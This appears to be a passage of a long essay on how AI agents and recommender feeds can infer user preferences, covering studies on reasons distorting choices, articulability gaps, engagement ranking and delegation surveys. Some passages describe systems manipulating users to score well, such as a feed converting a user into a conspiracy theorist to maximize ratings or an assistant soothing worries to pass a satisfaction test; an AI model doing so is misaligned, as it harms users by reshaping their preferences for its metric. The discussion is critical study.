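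Suppose a woman scores a Monet at 8 for atmosphere and 3 for subject, and a cat poster at 3 for atmosphere and 8 for subject. If atmosphere normally counts for 70% of her judgement and subject for 30%, the Monet gets 6.5 and the cat poster 4.5. Atmosphere is hard to describe, so the two weights might swap while she is writing down her reasons. The cat poster then gets 6.5 and the Monet 4.5, although she sees both pictures as she did before.

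The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For each painting, the averages were much closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. Since the other group clearly preferred the paintings, these reasons probably don't reflect what made the paintings appealing. The women's ratings correlated strongly with their reasons, at 0.93 on average. When they chose, they liked their posters at least as much as the other group did, so their disappointment seems to have developed later.

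The 14 women who wrote reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the women who took a painting without writing reasons (−0.10 against 0.23). This is hard to explain if writing reasons does harm only by leading people to the wrong poster. Some of the 14 may have switched from one painting to the other, or listing a picture's faults may have made it harder to enjoy. With so few people, the difference may also be chance.

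Writing down reasons seemed to affect people less if they knew about art. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who wrote reasons rated the paintings at 5.56 and those who did not at 7.39. Among women who had taken more courses, the figures were 6.50 and 6.25. The more experienced women also gave reasons that were mostly consistent with each other, so writing them down was less likely to change their minds. But Wilson and colleagues had data on courses for only 35 women, and the difference between the two levels of experience was not clearly significant (p = 0.10).

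If this account is right, an agent can safely ask why someone likes a can opener, which is Wilson and colleagues' example of something easy to explain. It should be more careful about asking a first-time buyer why they like a painting. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which focusing on a feeling, without trying to explain it, did not disrupt people's attitudes as giving reasons did. So an agent helping someone choose a kitchen might do better to ask which one they would prefer to cook in, instead of asking for their reasons.

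### How strong the evidence is

The poster study is very small. If one of the eight women who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster had taken a painting instead, the difference in choices would not have been statistically significant on the test the researchers apparently used. The participants were all women at one university, choosing among five posters.

An earlier paper reported similar results. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. The students who had analysed their reasons agreed with the experts less than those who had not. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.55 respectively, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses, and the choices of those who analysed their reasons agreed less with other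 students' evaluations of the courses.

Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether someone has chosen well for themselves. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no harm in preferring a jam the experts dislike, and the poster study avoided this problem by asking people about their own satisfaction. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been relying on blurred memories. Five students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too few people to support a conclusion. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with what they had just written.

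Neither study appears among the entries for the early 1990s in FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published experiments. That doesn't mean that attempts failed, since the catalogue may have missed some or nobody may have tried. Several later studies bear on the same question, but none of them settles it:

- *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006) is the closest follow-up. It reports that people can be more satisfied with a choice after a period of "unconscious thought", when something else occupies their attention. But the MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people in which such distraction did not improve decisions at all.
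- Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, had people rate things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. People who had to think hard about their reasons gave less consistent ratings of Chinese characters, paintings and jelly beans. The groups were small, and two of these three results only just reached significance.
- Giblin, Morewedge and Norton (2013), in *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering*, gave posters to 133 students. Those who thought carefully before choosing liked their posters as much as those who let their minds wander. But the researchers did not ask for reasons and measured satisfaction immediately, when Wilson's participants were happy with their posters too.
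- Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, had some people give reasons before rating their options, and found no significant difference.

Explaining their tastes can plausibly distort people's choices, but nobody has established how often or by how much.

Other evidence suggests that people understand their own choices fairly well. The opposite view goes back to Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between real films. The options differed on nine listed attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much weight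 they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with weights calculated from their choices.

The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy estimated that person's weights less accurately than the person did. People therefore seem to know more about their choices than they could infer from watching themselves.

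This is compatible with the poster study. Morris and colleagues gave participants the list of attributes and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, whereas the women looking at posters had to work out for themselves which qualities mattered. People may be good at saying how much a given quality matters to them but worse at identifying which qualities matter. If so, an agent will get better answers when its questions name the qualities, but it will still miss any that neither it nor the user thinks of.

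### Later satisfaction as a test

Wilson and colleagues judged each choice by how the person felt about it some weeks afterwards. An agent could also use this *later satisfaction test*. It requires no expert and no explanation from the user, so it could detect a preference like that of the school-supplies shopper, who discovered hers only after she had lost what she valued.

The test assumes that the later feeling is the better guide. Perhaps the women who took a cat poster were right about what they wanted that day, and the joke wore off. Their lower satisfaction would then show that people tire of funny posters faster than of paintings, not that giving reasons had misled them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the women who gave reasons and took paintings were also less satisfied. An experimenter could test it by randomly assigning the posters, without asking anyone for reasons,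 and measuring satisfaction again after three weeks.

The test also assumes that people's satisfaction depends on what they chose, but the act of choosing can create some of that satisfaction. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people came to prefer faces that they had "chosen" arbitrarily. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, experimenters had people pick the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly switched the faces before asking them to explain their choice. Afterwards, people's ratings moved towards the face they believed they had picked.

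This is a smaller problem in a randomized experiment, because both groups make a choice and the researchers look only at the difference between the groups. An agent with one user has no second group for comparison. If it picks a sofa and the user is happy with it a month later, the user might have been just as happy with any other sofa in the shop. For things people buy often, such as novels, the agent could make its own comparison by asking the user for reasons before a random half of the purchases, then seeing which half the user enjoyed more.

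How long to wait depends on the purchase. Three weeks may be enough for a poster, but it would reveal almost nothing about a pension. An agent that can influence its user's feelings may also do well on the test for bad reasons, as Alice's assistant would if it soothed her worries about fast food.

### What written criteria leave out

AI developers face a larger version of the poster problem. They often train language models using written criteria for a good answer or programs that check answers. If people value something the criteria leave out, training may remove it from the model's answers, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent sacrifices any attribute its proxy omits.

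Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much such criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with 317 million judgements that people had already made about them. These included editors' decisions, prizes, citations and votes on websites. The researchers divided the material into 42 tasks, such as predicting which academic papers win prizes, and compared three kinds of model on each:

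- The first used only programs that check something definite, such as whether a change to some software breaks any of its tests.
- The second added criteria in ordinary language, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, and had a language model score each text on them.
- The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and people's judgements of them. It also received the scores from the criteria.

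They scored each model by how often it ranked a text that people had favoured above one that they had not, so guessing earns 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the written criteria captured is then

(score with written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the trained model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria achieved 57% of the model's score (0.165/0.292). Spangher and colleagues call the other 43% an *articulability gap*, the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but not from the written criteria.

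| Field | Share of predictable preference the written criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8–26%, depending on the task |
| Software | 8–28%, depending on the task |
| Jokes | About 15% for votes on Reddit |
| Creative writing and peer review | 34–39% |

The figure for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words. Mathematics was harder to check automatically than its reputation suggests. On a question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness scored no more than 0.55 at predicting which answer the asker would accept, while written criteria such as a brief, clear argument scored about 0.65.

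The gap also depended on who was judging. Written criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes for academic papers, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. For fiction, they captured everything predictable about editors' best-of lists and 57% for the crowd's votes. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46). The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that some knowledge belongs to a group, whose members pick it up by taking part. Spangher and colleagues see their result as evidence for this.

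The criteria might have done badly only because the researchers had not found the right ones. To check, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the score by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria proposed in that round were new, the value still undiscovered is roughly

G × μ/(1 − μ)

Another long search should gain about as much as the last round if half the proposals are new, but only a ninth as much if a tenth are new. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. The estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so it could miss a rare criterion that matters a lot.

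### Why a gap is not proof of tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gaps they found consist of tacit knowledge, the kind that delivery drivers use but find hard to spell out. They have ruled out some other explanations, but several remain at least partly open.

A trained model can learn anything that predicts votes, even if it is unrelated to quality. For instance, stories posted at a busy time of day may get more votes. As the researchers corrected for more of these signals, the trained model's score on the Reddit stories fell from 0.79 towards an estimated 0.73. That is still above the ceiling for written criteria, but by only about half the original margin.

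The models also had different information. The trained model had read thousands of stories from the same forum, while the language model scoring the criteria read one story at a time. A criterion like "unlike the other entries" is easy to state, but nobody can apply it without having read the other entries. Two people compared texts that the trained model scored far above the criteria-based score with texts where the two scores were closer. The differences they described included novelty, clear writing and a twist at the end. Because they could name these qualities, part of the gap may come from how poorly a language model recognizes a quality from its description.

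The study also provides little information about any one person's tastes. Spangher and colleagues divide preference into a part that programs can check, a part that criteria can describe, a shared remainder, and "noise & personal preference", which they do not try to explain. If a reader loves stories about lighthouses, her vote counts as noise unless enough other readers share her taste. An agent trained on these judgements could learn what a forum's readers admire without learning anything about her tastes.

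### Selecting by the written list

The gap affects which texts a model selects. When the criteria and the trained model disagreed about which academic paper was cited more, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For accepted answers about mathematics, the ratio was only 1.4. The trained model chose better than the criteria in 13 of 16 such tasks.

Spangher and colleagues then used AI to generate 18 responses to each prompt in different styles, and added real human responses. They ranked the whole pool twice, once by the written criteria and once by the trained model. On average, the response ranked highest by the model was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria ranking, while the response ranked highest by the criteria was at about the 60th percentile in the model ranking. So choosing by the criteria did worse on the unwritten preferences than choosing by the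 model did on the written ones.

For a prompt about a necromancer, the top-ranked piece under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation and payoff. The trained model's top-ranked piece was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each piece came about tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

This resembles the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the evidence is limited. The trained model's input included the criteria's scores, so the stories it ranked highest were always likely to do fairly well on them. No person judged the AI-written stories, and the researchers have not yet trained a model against either ranking to see what would be lost.

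Writing more criteria may not help, even when people apply them. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who used the same written code under identical conditions and still disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to reviewing a colleague's work may be a record of its user's past choices.

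### Telling an agent or showing it

Ellis and Huang compared the two ways of informing an agent in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

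One agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the person's first 13 choices. Another received only the written instructions. The researchers also tried giving the agent other kinds of information:

| What the agent received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
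| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

People's choices between pairs of lotteries predicted their answers better than their written instructions did, but by less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions. The pairs had to be ones that people might reasonably decide either way, because nearly everyone chooses the same lottery when it is plainly better.

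The AI's instructions were in ordinary language and did about as well as the choices themselves, so these preferences could be put into words, but people hadn't done it. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" where the AI more often wrote about "expected value". This is a milder problem than a love of Monet that nobody can explain, and an agent could fix much of it by helping people write their instructions, provided the help is good enough. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it scored 71%, no better than with the instructions people had written themselves.

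The results varied widely from person to person. The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of people, the agent that read instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People who made more Allais-type choices were harder for both agents to predict, especially for the one that read instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated preferences, which take more words to describe.

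People could not tell which method served them better. When they had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. An agent therefore shouldn't rely on the user to judge whether what they say or what they have chosen before is the better guide. It could set aside some of the user's past choices and check which source predicts them better.

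### Learning the errors too

Ellis and Huang scored each agent by whether it matched the person's new choices. If someone made the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copied the mistake earned a point and an agent that avoided it lost one. The 74% therefore shows that past choices are better for predicting future choices, but it doesn't measure which agent people would have been happier with.

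With lotteries the difference may be small, but it would be large for the smoker who wishes to quit. His purchases predict that he will buy another packet tomorrow. If he wrote "don't order me cigarettes", an agent that followed the instruction would score badly by Ellis and Huang's measure while doing exactly what he wanted. He can state a wish to change that a record of his past behaviour cannot show. But people may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Someone who wishes they cooked every night may tell an agent that they do, and end up with vegetables they don't use. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that temptation and the desire to look good could make people's choices differ from their statements, and that it may then be unclear what they truly prefer.

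An agent that has both a user's choices and their instructions needs some way to settle conflicts between them. In the experiment, the two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the questions. When Claude had both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its conflicts. Ellis and Huang think this reflects how the companies trained the models. If so, whether an agent follows a user's instructions or their choices may depend on which company made its model, and not on which of the two is the mistake.

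It might be better for the agent to write a description based on the user's choices and let the user correct it. It might write, "You pay more to avoid early flights, and you order takeaway when you work late." The user could keep the first half and cross out the second. The description would include details the user would never have thought to write down, and the user could remove any habits they don't endorse.

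But the poster study is a reason to be careful here too. The women came to agree with plausible reasons they had written themselves, and a user might as easily accept a plausible description written by an agent. To check, the agent could use the corrected description for one month and the old record for another, then ask which month's choices the user would rather have kept.

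## Content feeds that treat impulses as preferences

When a user's choices conflict with their instructions, an agent has to decide which to follow. Social media feeds mostly follow choices, because users make thousands of them and give hardly any instructions. The school-supplies agent removed something its user valued, but a feed is more likely to make the opposite error of treating an impulse as a preference and catering to it every day.

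### How a feed learns from quick choices

*Engagement ranking* orders posts or videos by how likely the user is to click on them, share them or keep watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Users' responses then become data for later predictions.

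*Human bias in algorithm design*, a 2023 commentary by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, argues that designers wrongly assume users' behaviour shows what they would want if they thought about it. People who lack the time or energy to think fall back on habit and intuition, and the data record what they chose but not the state they were in. Someone may care about the economy and still read sports news every evening because that is all they can manage after work.

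People's choices also depend on when those choices take effect. People save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of their present income. An algorithm would infer that they like saving or that they don't, depending on which of these decisions it was trained on. Morewedge and colleagues call the immediately rewarding choice a "want" and the one that is better in the long run a "should". Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the site recommends.

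### A user with two parts

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than pursuing profit.

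The user in the model has an impulsive part and a reflective part, and sees one item at a time. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
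- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, the reflective part has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook them. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. The totals are:

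items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective part also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't open it if the expected value is negative. The table shows examples with W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
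| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

If a platform gradually made the original feed more moreish, visits would grow from 5 items to 10, at which point (p = 0.83) they would be worth nothing to the user. If moreishness increased any further, the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

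Visits would also have doubled in length if the platform had found content that stayed interesting for longer, but then their value would have doubled too. The platform can't distinguish these cases by the length of a visit, which is a small example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about behaviour in general. The padded feed is misleading even though the user has no impulsive part. It resembles a long series of instructional videos whose content would fit in one short video.

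Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because the items that hook people may be the ones they enjoy most on reflection. If v increases with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, the value of a visit to the original feed rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55 and then falls.

### Signs that a feed is too moreish

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking beyond visit length. A platform could survey people after their visits and compare the answers for long and short ones. If p is greater than q, longer visits are worth less on average beyond some length. The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the model, the unwanted part of a visit averages p/(1 − p) items, so the answers give an estimate of p. But the platform shouldn't simply minimize unwanted time, because people who never open the app have none.

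Other signs don't require asking users anything. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the feed has probably become more moreish. The platform could also insert a pause, which gives users who are only hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. Many departures straight after a pause suggest a high p, but this is at best weak evidence, since an interruption can also spoil something a person was enjoying.

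Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment with a much longer pause, in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater wellbeing, and afterwards they used Facebook 22% less than before. Morewedge and colleagues reasonably infer that some of the earlier use was habit. But the users resumed most of their earlier use, and the experiment can't show whether they had missed Facebook or had just fallen back into the habit.

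### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. Each user then read the tweets collected for them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

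Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger than the recent ones (0.75 standard deviations), and the algorithm's choices generally left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a feed of recent tweets. The algorithm, then, seems to have kept people's attention with political tweets they would rather not have seen. But turning it off altogether would probably have made the rest of the feed a little worse, so an agent would do better to treat political tweets separately.

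The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. The rated tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents, since there were only about 20 and about half had been picked for engagement.

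### Rebuilding a feed around what people say they want

Later experiments changed the feeds that people used. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension asks brief questions about particular videos as they scroll. It then simulates viewing habits that fit their answers, so that YouTube's algorithm responds to those as well, and it adds and removes videos directly. For ten days, eight people used the full version and seven used a version that left them to update their preferences themselves.

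In the full version, 49.3% of the videos matched something the person had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% in the other version. These videos took up 58.7% of viewing time in the full version and 21.0% in the other. This is encouraging because it suggests that people did not ask for worthy videos and then skip them. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much content they saw that they had asked to avoid, or in the share of viewing time they spent on it. People mostly asked for topics and seldom mentioned compulsive use or the pace of the feed.

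The seven people who got no prompts made only one revision to their written preferences in total, while those who got prompts averaged 11.5 revisions each. One of the seven forgot that the system existed. An agent therefore can't assume that people who leave their settings alone are happy with their feed.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed they would like, made up of posts from the social network Bluesky. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The other half wrote a second description with a list of things to consider. Everyone compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their second.

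| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with a list | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, but many of those who preferred their first feed found the new one too repetitive. They had wanted variety but hadn't said so, and the more detailed description removed it.

The interview also changed how people judged posts. People who had done it gave lower ratings even to posts from their first feed, which they had described before the interview began. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. If so, the lower ratings may be more accurate. But the interview may have just made people fussier, as writing down their reasons may have made some of Wilson's participants enjoy their paintings less. Asking both groups to rate ordinary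 posts again a month later would show whether the stricter standard lasts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which randomly gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives promoted content that the researchers expected to reduce political hostility, such as compassionate posts or reliable news, rather than ranking posts by users' own judgement. An index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a feed designed for a social purpose doesn't always reduce use.

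Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the feeds that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Society might reasonably accept that decline, but an agent that works for one person would need their permission, because its job is to improve the feed for them.

### When reflective answers are biased too

A watch list full of documentaries may show what someone wants to see, or only what kind of person they would like to be. Studies that ask people about their tastes have the same problem. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce it by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants found their feeds more satisfying than one built for engagement, and the news sources in their feeds were more reliable.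 But people may choose more serious reading for somebody else than they would enjoy themselves. The researchers also deliberately selected people whose choices differed from their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common that gap is.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) suggests another way to check. It describes an experiment that re-ranked people's X feeds by a single value and tested whether they could tell the result from their normal feed. The experiment used values that participants considered important, because people may struggle to recognize values they don't really hold. If someone says they want wisdom in their feed but can't tell when it is there, an agent has some reason to doubt that they would miss it.

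Slow thinking doesn't remove every bias either. Morewedge and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook in which an algorithm trained on quick behaviour, the posts people read, was more biased against other groups than one trained on a slower decision, whom to add as a friend. Milli and colleagues found something closer to the opposite for politics: using people's considered answers to choose posts removed their opponents from the feed. An agent that always followed users' considered answers would act on that bias, just as an engagement feed acts on impulses.

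People may also be wrong to disown some of their pleasures. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's real ones, so every item after that part has had enough counts as worthless. If the user's enjoyment of those later items is worth 0.5 each, the very moreish feed is worth 3 per visit, not 1. If it is worth 1 each, the extra items do no harm. The model doesn't determine which figure is right, because that depends on whether enjoyment counts when the person doesn't endorse it.

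It seems harsh to give no weight to an evening of comedy because the viewer thinks they should have watched a documentary, but less harsh if they wanted to be asleep. Morewedge and colleagues accept that people enjoy many of the shows Netflix recommends. They favour combining behaviour with stated preferences rather than relying on stated preferences alone, since people often can't explain their intuitive choices.

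An agent could gather more evidence by making the reflective choice as easy as the impulsive one. With the user's agreement, it could automatically start the documentary on some evenings and the comedy on others, then ask the next morning which evenings they would repeat. Someone who keeps abandoning documentaries after ten minutes, and is glad to have done so, probably aspires to watch them but does not tacitly prefer them.

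### Feeds that change what people want

Asking people afterwards assumes that the feed has not changed their standards. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first recommendation at −100 and each later one at 100, so his ratings total 100 after three recommendations and 800 after ten. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives as he sees each recommendation will therefore convert him whenever it can make more than two.

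Bob would pass a later satisfaction test, because by then he approves of his feed. Using only his original preferences would protect him in this case, but not if he were already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system. The system would then keep him one by continuing to show him the videos, even though he would stop wanting them if it stopped. Having the system plan only a short way ahead reduces some incentives to influence him, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create others.

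The numbers also don't show whether the influence was bad. If the videos taught chess, which Bob expected to hate but came to love, the ratings could be the same, and most people would be pleased for him. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable. An agent needs another standard, such as whether the videos misled Bob.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's algorithmic feed can have lasting effects. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard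 deviations in a conservative direction. After the switch, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had started following because of the algorithm. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so some of the asymmetry may come from differences between the groups. The algorithm had no significant effect on party loyalty or wellbeing, and the study doesn't show that anyone designed the algorithm to change opinions.

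The result still complicates several of the earlier tests, because turning a feed off for a month does not undo the effects of having used it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their comparison, because Twitter's algorithm had probably influenced which accounts people followed, and so which recent tweets they saw.

Comparing users with similar people who were randomly kept off a feed can show that the feed changed them, but not which group's preferences an agent should serve. For a single user, the agent could record what they want before recommending anything, and later point out where their choices have moved away from that record. Bob might then notice the change and object. If he approved, that would be weak evidence, because the videos had already changed the standard he was using.

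## AI assistants that shop, plan and write for a user

A content feed makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so it collects plenty of evidence about each user, even if much of it is misleading. An assistant that books trips, drafts emails and manages money makes many kinds of decisions, some of them perhaps only once a year. It can also take over a whole activity the first time someone asks, so it would help to know beforehand which activities people want to keep doing themselves.

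### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. There were 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from every area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

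People were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning (2.26), running a household (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). They were less willing for work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93), and least willing for mental health and emotional support (1.51). These averages conceal a lot of disagreement:

| Area | Average | Hand over nothing | Hand over everything |
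|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

More than a third of these people wanted either full help with their finances or none, so an agent that gave everyone the average amount would disappoint them.

The survey also asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully do the task, which comes close to asking about an experiential preference. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with wanting 0.077 points less automation, after adjustment for trust, expected savings and other factors. An extremely worried person would therefore want only about 0.3 points less automation than a person who was not worried at all. Each extra point of trust in the AI went with a change about six times as large, toward more automation. A second analysis,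 which treated the answers as ordered categories, found that each extra point of worry went with 20% lower odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

The adjustment may hide part of the link because it held constant how much people wanted the AI to lead, and someone afraid of losing an activity will probably want to lead it themselves. The main analysis also left out how people felt about doing the task, although the survey included that question for everyone who had done the task before.

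All the answers were also hypothetical, which is a bigger problem. Before August, the school-supplies shopper would probably have reported little worry about handing over her list, because she learned what she valued by losing it. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers may change once they have used a real agent. The participants also knew more about AI than most people do. On average, fewer than 60 of them judged each task, so the survey is a better guide to broad areas than to single tasks.

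In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers first talked aloud about their work and considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared for their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI to do it. The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, and in most of the favourable answers workers said automation would free up time for more valuable work. The later survey's average for work tasks would be 2.96 on this scale, close to the midpoint, so the two studies roughly agree.

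Shao and colleagues also compared what workers wanted with how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. A company that inferred what people wanted from usage would have almost entirely missed these workers. But use might also have been low because the occupations were small, or because a chatbot couldn't yet do the tasks.

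### Approving the result

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the usable answers, people wanted the AI to carry it out, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them. In about a quarter, they wanted both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any.

The researchers conclude that people prefer an agent that does much of the work and leaves important decisions to them. That is plausible, but people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have taken it for granted.

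Approval protects people from bad results, but as the shopper found, it can't give back an activity they enjoyed. Writing may involve a similar loss, since someone could approve every word of a wedding speech and still wish they had written it. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people who published text that an AI had written for them felt less ownership of it. In another study they cite, young professionals felt less sense of accomplishment when ChatGPT took the challenge out of their work.

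### Users who have no answer yet

Asking people what they want only works if they know. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that users often have no preference to report until they learn more. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may not know that boots differ in the depth of their tread, let alone which depth would suit the trail. Borrowing from economics, Saracay and colleagues sort the features of a product by what a person needs before forming a preference:

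- For **search features**, such as price, a question is enough.
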